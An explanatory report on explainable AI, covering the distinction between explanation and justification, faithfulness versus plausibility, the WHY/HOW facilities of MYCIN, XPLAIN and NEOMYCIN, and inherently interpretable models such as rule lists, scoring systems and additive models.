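# Explainable AI: how systems can answer questions about their outputs and justify them

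## What it means to explain or justify an output

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is the part of computer science that studies how people can find out why an AI system produced a given output and whether they should rely on it. It dates to the expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, which could display the rules behind its advice. Interest then faded, but returned in the 2010s as machine learning systems, whose decision rules no person had written, spread into medicine, lending and the courts.

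A machine learning model is a mathematical function that contains adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure runs the model on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A neural network is a model built in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new internal numbers, called activations, for each input. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly.

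Such a model can be opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. Anyone with the file can read every weight and reproduce an output by redoing the arithmetic, but the steps don't correspond to anything in the subject matter. Someone who traces a credit model's billion multiplications learns that the last sum fell below a threshold, but not whether the applicant's debts affected the result. Examining a single weight doesn't help much either, because its effect depends on the others. Single weights are hard to interpret even in linear models, which add up weighted inputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether old age, infancy and weak immunity are also among the inputs. In Communications of the ACM's *AI, Explain Yourself*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compares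 what a network learns from thousands of cat pictures to a gut instinct. People who recognize a cat can point afterwards to its ears and tail, but in his view that list does not explain the recognition, and producing it is a different task.

Many systems run without explaining their outputs, either because errors do little harm or because people have come to trust the system after long testing. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the examples of sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions. It traces the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, no one can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or write a formula for fair lending that covers every bias. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers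 can quantify, as with the error in a missile's estimated position. When a specification is incomplete, examining the system's reasons is one way to notice what is missing.

### Interpretability, transparency, explainability

Researchers in explainable AI have never agreed on a term for their goal. Lipton observed that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it referred to several different ideas. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works. Another is post hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model but may not reveal how it works.

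Lipton argues that transparency comes in degrees and applies at different levels. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree represents patients with blood pressure above 150. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Training a linear model, for example, provably settles on a unique solution, but Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs trains predictably, but nobody could work through it by hand, and a small neural network may be easier to follow.

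Other definitions divide the terms differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...", which covers both transparency and post hoc explanation. They add that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses interpretability and explainability interchangeably to mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explanation as one way to achieve that understanding. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues against using the terms interchangeably, because explaining a black box is a different task from designing a readable model. According to the survey, the mixed vocabulary has made the literature hard for even specialists to follow.

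Standardization has not settled the matter. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term, defined as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". By this definition, a system may be explainable to the engineer who built it but not to the borrower it turns down. The document's March 2025 draft defines transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources and known limitations, to those it concerns. A company could meet that definition by publishing a good data sheet for a network that Lipton would call opaque because nobody can follow it.

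People use the terms "transparency" and "post hoc explanation" loosely, so this report gives each one a single meaning. A model is transparent if a person can inspect and follow its actual workings. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate step produces after the model has given its output.

### A loan refused

A small example helps with the remaining distinctions. A lender approves an application if and only if the applicant's income is steady and, in addition, either the applicant's debt is low or there is a guarantor, a person who promises to repay if the borrower does not. In symbols:

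approve = steady income AND (low debt OR guarantor)

Suppose a lender sorts applicants by three yes-or-no facts: whether they have steady income, low debt and a guarantor. That makes eight possible kinds of applicant. The lender approves the three kinds that have steady income and also have low debt, a guarantor or both. It refuses an applicant with steady income, high debt and no guarantor.

The rule might be a single line of code in the lender's computer, or a neural network might compute it after training on years of the lender's decisions. Both would give the same outputs for the eight kinds of applicant, but no weight in the network would be labelled "guarantor".

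### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how or why a system produced a given output. A justification gives grounds for thinking that the output is correct or acceptable, whether or not those grounds played a part in producing it. Suppose a program refuses someone a loan. "The program found high debt and no guarantor" explains the refusal. "People with high debt and no guarantor often fail to repay" is offered as a justification, and if true, it would support the refusal even if the program had decided at random.

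Miller distinguishes justification from explanation in much the same way. A justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports the view that a system can supply justifications while its internal procedures stay unclear to the user. ITI (2022), a technology industry association, describes explainability as answering why a system made its decision without arguing that the decision was the best one.

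The ISO/IEC draft is less strict about what counts as an explanation. It distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is merely sufficient for choosing that decision, but it counts either as an explanation once it is put in understandable terms. By that definition, a lender who finds respectable grounds for the coin-tosser's refusals has explained them, even though a coin toss decided them. This seems a good reason to keep "explanation" and "justification" distinct.

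Explaining an output doesn't necessarily justify it, or vice versa. Suppose a lender's program refused a loan applicant because of her street address. Telling her so would fully explain the refusal but not justify it. Or suppose she had twice failed to repay a loan, but the program never examined that fact. The lender would have a decent justification for the refusal, but it would be giving a false explanation if it presented those defaults as the program's reason.

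### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing systems, ask researchers to distinguish between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

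The danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation is greatest where a system learns to explain by imitating people. Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, describes a network that researchers trained both to recognize birds and to write captions. Asked about a toucan, it could point to the huge, colorful bill, as a birdwatcher would. But Jacovi and Goldberg note that when training rewards explanations for resembling human ones, nothing guarantees that they are faithful. The classifier might have relied on the foliage behind the bird. Lipton points out that people also give misleading explanations, and that admissions and hiring decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination. When a right to explanation was taking shape in European law, Lipton asked how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

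An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of its input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

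Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful will not work, for a reason that is close to a point of logic: if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind them, whose validity they leave open:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently must then be unfaithful.
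- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar outputs. Explanations that jump about between near-identical cases are then suspect.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. A tester can then delete the parts that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes.

Two of these are hard to apply even to the simple loan rule. One program could check income, then debt, then the guarantor, while another could look up the applicant in a table with eight rows. Both would make the same decision for every applicant, but by different steps. The inputs also don't contribute independently, since a guarantor determines the decision for an applicant with steady income and high debt but makes no difference for one whose debt is low.

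Jacovi and Goldberg also think it futile to demand perfect faithfulness, which they call a "unicorn". An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will differ from the model somewhere. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. When the explanation is itself a rule that yields decisions, one existing measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the rule agrees with the model. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "We approve people with steady income and low debt." This agrees with the real rule for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. The exception is the person with steady income, high debt and a guarantor, which the refused applicant could become by finding a guarantor. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity on average and still be wrong about the one case that matters to the person asking.

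### The questions people ask

Which simplifications are harmless depends on the question. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and considers perhaps the most important lesson for AI to be that people's why-questions are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the other. Miller calls what happened the fact and what the questioner had expected the foil. If someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the answer "Because she was hot" is adequate if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is inadequate if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either act.

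The refused applicant may have one of several foils in mind. She may wonder why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbor, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. Such questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer only has to cover the difference between fact and foil. If the neighbor has the same steady income and high debt but also has a guarantor, a complete answer need only mention the guarantor. People rarely state the foil, however, so the system has to infer it or ask. Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, are about a plain fact and have no foil.

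"Why" is also ambiguous because it can refer to a cause or a purpose. Miller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People who ask why planets are spherical want to know how the shape came about, while those who ask why ball bearings are spherical want to know what it is for. "Why do you require a guarantor?" can be read either way. The lender could describe how the requirement got into the program or state what the requirement is meant to achieve, but neither answer would show that the requirement is right.

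In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) approached explanation from product design. They reviewed existing explanation methods, identified which user questions each could answer, and grouped the questions into nine categories. Three cover the data the system learned from, its output and its performance. "How" questions are about the system's overall logic, while "why" and "why not" questions are about a single result. "What if" questions are about what a changed input would do, "how to be that" questions are about which change would produce a different result, and "how to still be this" questions are about how much could change without changing the result.

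Explanation methods differ in how many kinds of question they can address. Scores for the importance of each input in one prediction address "why" and little else, while a near-identical case with a different outcome can also address "why not" and "how to be that". *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later turned the matching of methods to questions into a design procedure that starts with users' questions and chooses the technique to fit them.

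The refused applicant might ask the following five questions.

| Question | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you refuse me?" | Why | Your debt is high and you have no guarantor. |
| "Why did you not approve me, when my income is steady?" | Why not | Steady income is necessary but not enough; you also need low debt or a guarantor. |
| "What would I have to change to get the loan?" | How to get another result | Bring your debt down or find a guarantor. Either will do if your income stays steady. |
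| "Would a guarantor help someone whose debt is low?" | What if, and how the system works in general | No. With steady income that person gets the loan anyway, and without it a guarantor does not help. |
| "Why is it right to require a guarantor?" | Justification | The rule contains no answer. |

Anyone who can read the rule can work out the first four answers. Answering the last question requires facts and values from outside the rule: how often such borrowers default, what a default costs, and whether it is fair to favor people who have solvent relatives.

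### Two tests for a method of explanation

Even if a designer prepares replies to all five questions, people will ask others. Liao and colleagues roughly measured how many questions a prepared list misses. They interviewed 20 designers at IBM about the company's AI products and collected 170 questions that users ask, or might ask. The nine prepared categories covered 124 of them, some in forms that the sample questions had missed. The researchers set aside another 22 that did not generalize across AI products, such as a request for the summary of an article. The categories did not cover the remaining 24, about one in seven. In these, users wanted to know how the system would change over time, what a term meant, why a certain feature counted at all, and how other people had fared with the system. The figures come from one company and from designers speaking for their users, so they are better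 evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

The unanswered question is often a follow-up to one the system has answered. One designer in the study, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, had tried a method that named the features behind each prediction. It could show that an item was predicted not to sell because it was boot cut, but it could not answer her next question, which was whether a skinny cut would have done better.

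Miller makes the same point with an invented dialogue about a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The user asks why a picture was labeled "spider" instead of "beetle", and the explanation agent cites the eight legs. The user later objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the label wasn't "octopus". The correct reply is that the program classifies only arthropods, which is a fact about its purpose that the user couldn't learn from the legs in the picture.

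The first test of a method is whether it can answer an unanticipated question, one for which its designers prepared neither an answer nor a dedicated answering routine. A refusal letter that gives a standard reason answers the applicant's "why" but not her next question, whether a guarantor would help someone whose debt is low. The second test is whether the answers are faithful.

Either test is easy to pass if you ignore the other. A complete printout of a network's weights and activations is a faithful record, but it doesn't help the applicant understand the decision. A modern language model, which can write out a chain of thought before it answers, will respond to almost any question about its own output, but the response may have little to do with the computation that produced that output. People may be in a similar position, since, as Lipton remarks, the processes by which they make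 decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them.

The second test applies only to explanations. If the lender defends the guarantor requirement with figures on unpaid loans, the applicant should ask whether the figures are correct and whether they support the requirement. Whether the program used them matters only if the lender claims it did.

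## Rule-based programs that answered "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University built the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. A doctor answered its questions about a patient at a computer terminal, and the program worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning its knowledge consisted largely of rules its builders had obtained from human experts.

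MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule MYCIN was working on in the programming language LISP. The group soon saw that displaying the rule in English would give doctors a partial justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with the commands WHY and HOW. In the group's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

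### A rule, a tree and a dialogue

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the finished explanation facility worked. Under MYCIN's Rule 009, if an organism grown in a patient's culture is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (roughly spherical), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premises are definitely true.

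MYCIN generated the English version of Rule 009 automatically. Its builders composed every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions, each of which had an English template with blanks for MYCIN to fill in. MYCIN could therefore also translate any new rule made from the same primitives.

MYCIN reasoned backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. If a rule needed a fact MYCIN lacked, finding that fact became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by trying more rules or asking the doctor. It also built a history tree. Each node recorded a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. A subgoal appeared below the goal whose rule had required it.

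In one published consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had acquired the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. Because "why" alone can mean several things, MYCIN first printed its interpretation, that the doctor was asking why this fact was important to determine. It then displayed Rule 037, listing the premises already established separately from the one still open. The organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had also not acquired the infection in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved one level up the tree and explained that it was determining the organism's category in order to identify the organism using Rule 003.

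The doctor then went down the tree instead, using "HOW 1.3" to ask how MYCIN had established the third premise in its first answer, that the organism was facultative. MYCIN cited Rule 027, which had given .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When the doctor used "HOW 1.1" to ask the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

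### The questions MYCIN's designers foresaw

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN classified each question by comparing its words with a dictionary of about 1,400 terms and some 50 patterns, then passed it to a "specialist", a routine that answered only that type of question. Five types concerned the current patient: what value MYCIN had assigned to a property, how it had arrived at that value, how it had used a given fact, why it had not looked for a fact, and what a particular rule had contributed.

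If a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the specialist for such questions looked up the rules that could have concluded "streptococcus" and found only Rule 033. It then checked the history tree and found that MYCIN had never tried this rule, because the rule applies only to cocci and MYCIN had already established with certainty that the organism was a rod. This is a reasonable answer to a contrastive question of the kind Miller describes, and any programmer could check the lookup that produced it.

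Scott and colleagues write that they "tried to anticipate all types of questions a user might ask". Because they anticipated types rather than individual questions, MYCIN could answer a "how do you know" question about a patient and a combination of rules that no designer had considered, which a list of prepared replies could not do. MYCIN could not answer questions outside its five types. It had no general routine for comparing things, for example, so a doctor who wondered whether two organisms were the same had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers. Nor did any of the types cover what MYCIN would have concluded if one of the facts had been different.

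The retrospective adds two failures that the project's members found when they reviewed MYCIN's poor answers. MYCIN did not treat questions as part of a dialogue, so users had to state the subject again in every question. Some simple questions could also mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

### What a replayed trace leaves out

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, William Swartout was working on explanations for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis. This group of drugs, derived from the foxglove, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the effective dose is close to the poisonous one. The program reduced the dose for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive.

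Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reports informal trials from the spring of 1979. Medical students and fellows ran the digitalis advisor and asked questions aloud, and Swartout tried to answer them while a tape recorder ran. Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body. Others asked for a justification. When one user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Users also asked what the program's own questions meant. One did not know how to answer when the program asked whether a patient's renal function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but steadily. Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, so the trials don't show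 how often such questions occur.

The simplest way to make a program answer questions is canned text, where the programmer guesses the questions and stores the replies. Swartout makes three objections. If someone changes the program but forgets to change the text, the replies no longer match what the program does. The programmer has to foresee every question, which for a large system is "a nearly impossible task". And because the computer treats all stored sentences much alike, the program cannot use its replies to draw an analogy or to give the same answer in less detail.

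MYCIN and the existing version of the Digitalis Advisor avoided the first problem by translating their own code, and records of its execution, into English, so that, as Swartout puts it, "consistency between explanation and code is assured". But the translation included everything in the code. When a patient had myxedema, a disease caused by low thyroid function, the advisor reported that it had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions" and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and a doctor could easily miss the medically important fact that the program was about to cut the dose by a third.

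The translation also omits anything that isn't in the code, which Swartout considered the more serious problem. When a user asked why the advisor had asked for the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was true, but it didn't tell the doctor why calcium mattered. The programmer had used that reason to write the code, but the code ran just as well without it, as a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Similarly, the loan applicant who asks why it is right to require a guarantor won't be given the reason.

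### XPLAIN

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the advisor and record how it did so. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes the resulting system, which starts from two bodies of knowledge that people supply.

The domain model contains facts about causes. For example, a high level of digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. This effect, called increased automaticity, can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium or low potassium in the blood also increases automaticity. Medical students learn such facts in lectures, but the facts alone do not determine what a doctor should do.

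The domain principles contain the methods. One of them, slightly simplified, has three parts:

- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Rationale: some finding causes a dangerous deviation, and an increased level of the drug causes the same deviation.
- Method: if the finding exists, reduce the dose; if not, maintain it.

An automatic programmer, the Writer, starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it down into more specific goals. For "anticipate toxicity", it selects the principle above and searches the domain model for findings that fit the rationale. High calcium and low potassium both fit because, like digitalis, they lead to fibrillation through automaticity. The Writer copies the method for each, replacing "finding" with "calcium" or "potassium", and keeps refining the new goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication. These operations make up the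 finished advisor. XPLAIN stores the tree of goals above them, called the refinement structure, along with the facts that matched each rationale.

The two copies do not specify what to do when a patient has both high calcium and low potassium, so the Writer makes this a further goal. It can place the checks one after the other, so that the patient gets both reductions, but only if the domain model shows that neither condition causes the other and that their effects are additive. It must also choose a reduction that multiplies the dose by a constant, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

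When the new advisor requests the calcium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN builds a reply from the refinement structure. It first uses the goal to explain that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then fills calcium into the rationale to explain that increased calcium also causes increased automaticity. Finally, it uses the method to explain that the system will reduce the dose if it observes increased calcium. XPLAIN omits bookkeeping steps because the principles label them as of interest only to programmers. The doctor can also ask for the arithmetic. In one of Swartout's examples, the calcium level was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

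Such a reply both explains and justifies the step, because the Writer derived the step from the reasons in the reply. The quality of the justification depends on the domain model, which includes the claim that calcium increases automaticity but no evidence for it.

Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium, but it did not fit the principle because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. Swartout consulted the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys rather than making patients more sensitive to it, so it belonged in a different part of the program. The old advisor's explanation of how it handled myxedema was faithful, but a doctor could not have told from it that the step was wrong.

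XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the old advisor but never completely replaced it. It could not answer questions about what a term meant, such as the one about stable kidneys. It also could not explain the conditions that the Writer checks before combining two reductions, although Swartout acknowledges that whether two effects add together is a medical question that doctors might well ask.

### The reasons behind MYCIN's rules

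William Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanation facility, reached a similar conclusion when he developed GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He was surprised at how little the existing explanations could help students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) identifies what was missing.

MYCIN lacked the medical reasoning behind its rules. For example, it had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolors the teeth, but neither fact was in the program. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it, for instance if the infection could kill the child and tetracycline would cure it. MYCIN's certainty factors were also hard to interpret. Clancey found that in many rules they combined the probability of a diagnosis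 with the importance of not overlooking it. MYCIN could therefore report a number accurately, but no one could tell from the program what it measured.

MYCIN also could not explain the strategy behind its questions. Several rules check whether the patient has meningitis before they check whether the meningitis is bacterial. The people who wrote these rules were working from the general to the specific, as doctors do, but MYCIN stored only the order of the clauses, not the reason for it. In other cases, the order of the questions had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had typed them in, so a student who looked for medical sense in the sequence would have been misled.

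When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. He therefore did not think the experts had simply neglected to write their reasons down. Some familiar justifications are also false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited that explanation, but Clancey still considers it a useful way to remember the rule. A program that stored it would give students a plausible but false justification.

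Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which keeps diagnostic strategy separate from medical knowledge. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, describe 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out, none of which mentions medicine. When NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient called Mary has a fever and the user types WHY, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. If the user keeps typing WHY, NEOMYCIN gives reasons from higher levels of the strategy. The user can also ask for the same explanations without the medical details.

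The improvement took a lot of work. Clancey reports that untangling MYCIN's rules took many hours with the people who had written them. Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN could not adequately explain behavior produced by any control step left in ordinary program code, so they had to rewrite two of MYCIN's low-level functions as tasks and metarules. The metarules themselves still lacked justifications.

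### Answering the next question

NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN could give better reasons than MYCIN, but neither was built for conversation. The Explainable Expert Systems project, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, extended XPLAIN's approach and tried to fix this. *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris's final report on the project, criticizes conventional systems for producing "one-shot" explanations. These systems could present each explanation in only one way, so a user who did not understand it could not get another version.

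Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe a system that plans its explanations. It starts with a goal for the conversation, such as persuading the user to do something, and chooses among stored strategies for achieving it. It records the goal, the strategies it used and its assumptions about the user. If the user then asks a vague follow-up question or doesn't understand, the system can use this record to interpret the question or elaborate on its answer.

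*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) describes an advisor that helps people improve programs written in Common Lisp. In one example, the advisor recommends that a user replace the instruction SETQ with SETF. To persuade the user, the advisor's planner appeals to a goal they share, making the program easier to maintain. It therefore mentions only one of the differences between the instructions, which is that SETQ can assign a value to a simple variable, whereas SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable". The system's model of this user indicates that the term is new to them, so the planner adds a one-sentence definition, which it would omit for a user who knew the term.

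The record of each plan also let users ask about part of an explanation by pointing at it (Moore and Swartout, 1990, *Pointing*). This works only if the system has recorded what that part was for.

Moore and Paris state that an explanation facility must handle types of question that "may not be foreseen at design time". They propose making the facility easy to extend, so that someone can add a new type of question or a new strategy later. Such additions help later users more than the person who has just asked. Many of the strategies did not depend on the subject, however, and the project reused a considerable number of them in systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for advising doctors in a cardiac intensive care unit. Later dialogue systems for learned models faced the same problem of matching freely worded questions to a limited set of operations.

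### Why the answers were faithful

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they came from the program that had produced the advice. MYCIN printed a translation of the rule it had run, and its history tree was a record it had made while running. If an expert changed a certainty factor from .8 to .6, the next explanation would contain .6 without anyone editing the text. Moore and Paris call this fidelity, and they require an explanation facility to build its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems.

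MYCIN only partly met that requirement. Its specialists read the rules but not the interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rule to try next. Scott and colleagues built their own knowledge of the interpreter into each specialist. If a programmer had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, some of MYCIN's answers could have become false. Swartout found the same weakness in canned text.

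Explaining a program's output this way requires a record of what ran and a program whose parts correspond to things the user can name. Swartout's translations were understandable only when programmers had given the code a structure and variable names that made sense to a doctor. A neural network's computation can be recorded, but training does not give the network parts that users can name.

XPLAIN's justifications are even harder to reproduce in a trained model, because they depend on a record of why each step is in the program. An engineer could save every adjustment to every weight during training, but each adjustment was made because it was expected to reduce the error on some examples, which doesn't tell a doctor why calcium matters.

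Swartout also considered the reverse approach, in which a system would analyze a finished program to recover the principles behind it. The idea appealed to him because it would work on programs written without explanation in mind. But he expected that the analyzer would need as much knowledge of the subject as XPLAIN did, and that it would often find more than one set of principles that fit the same code. He was thinking of programs that people had written for reasons, and a learned network may have no such reasons to recover.

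*Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) concludes that systems based on machine learning cannot explain themselves because they are usually black boxes. It also argues that researchers in explainable AI have avoided this problem by redefining "explanation". It proposes returning to explicit knowledge, supplemented by machine learning. This would restore the conditions under which MYCIN's answers were faithful, but it would also bring back much of the work of writing that knowledge down, and Clancey's physicians often could not say why their own rules were right.

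## Models built so that people can read them

MYCIN's rules were readable because people had written them. Training can also produce a readable model if designers restrict the model's form, for example to a few rules, a short list of points or a sum of simple curves. The model then serves as its own explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls such models inherently interpretable and argues that they should replace black boxes for decisions that can seriously harm someone.

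### Trees, rule lists and points

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines what comes next. The loan rule can be written as a small tree. The first question is whether the applicant has a steady income, and anyone who doesn't is refused. Applicants with a steady income are approved if their debt is low. If their debt is high, the next question is about a guarantor.

A learning algorithm chooses the questions by looking at past cases. Older algorithms add one question at a time, taking whichever looks best at that moment, and then prune the ones that don't help. Rudin complains that they may end up with 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate. Newer algorithms look for the best small model by minimizing this sum:

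share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

The number λ is the accuracy the designer will give up to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

An algorithm called CORELS solves this problem for rule lists, in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. Trying every possible list could take a laptop until the end of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them. In under a minute, it found the best list for a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

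- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A scoring system adds up points instead. The loan rule can also be written this way, with two points for steady income, one for low debt and one for a guarantor, and approval at three points or more. Doctors have devised hundreds of scoring systems by hand, but making them accurate is difficult, and one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months on a single score. The RiskSLIM algorithm learns the points from data, allowing only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalizing each extra item. One of its models estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years.

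| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 percent. At 25, the same person would score 1, for a risk of 50 percent.

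### Additive models and the asthma patients

A generalized additive model gives each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The inputs x₁ to xₙ might include a patient's age and temperature, and b is a constant. Training fits each curve f to the data, and the curve's height at the patient's value is the amount this input adds. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a probability p it is usually the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A reader can plot every curve and read each input's contribution to a prediction from it, whereas methods such as SHAP estimate contributions for a black box. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps.

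The best-known example comes from a project in the 1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model learned a set of rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors on the project explained that hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had kept their risk low.

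The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the team decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data with an additive model that included terms for pairs of inputs. It was as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. The asthma effect and a similar one for chronic lung disease each had a separate term, and doctors could edit or remove any term they distrusted.

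The asthma term accurately described both the model and the records. But the model contained nothing about why asthma patients survived, so recognizing the danger required knowing how hospitals worked.

### Models with named concepts in the middle

Points and curves work when each input already means something, as age does. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself. Koh and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model, which has two parts:

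input → named concepts → output

The first part, usually a neural network, estimates how strongly each concept applies. The second part computes the output from those estimates alone, often as a weighted sum. Training requires examples labeled with both the right output and the right concepts, and it penalizes errors in either.

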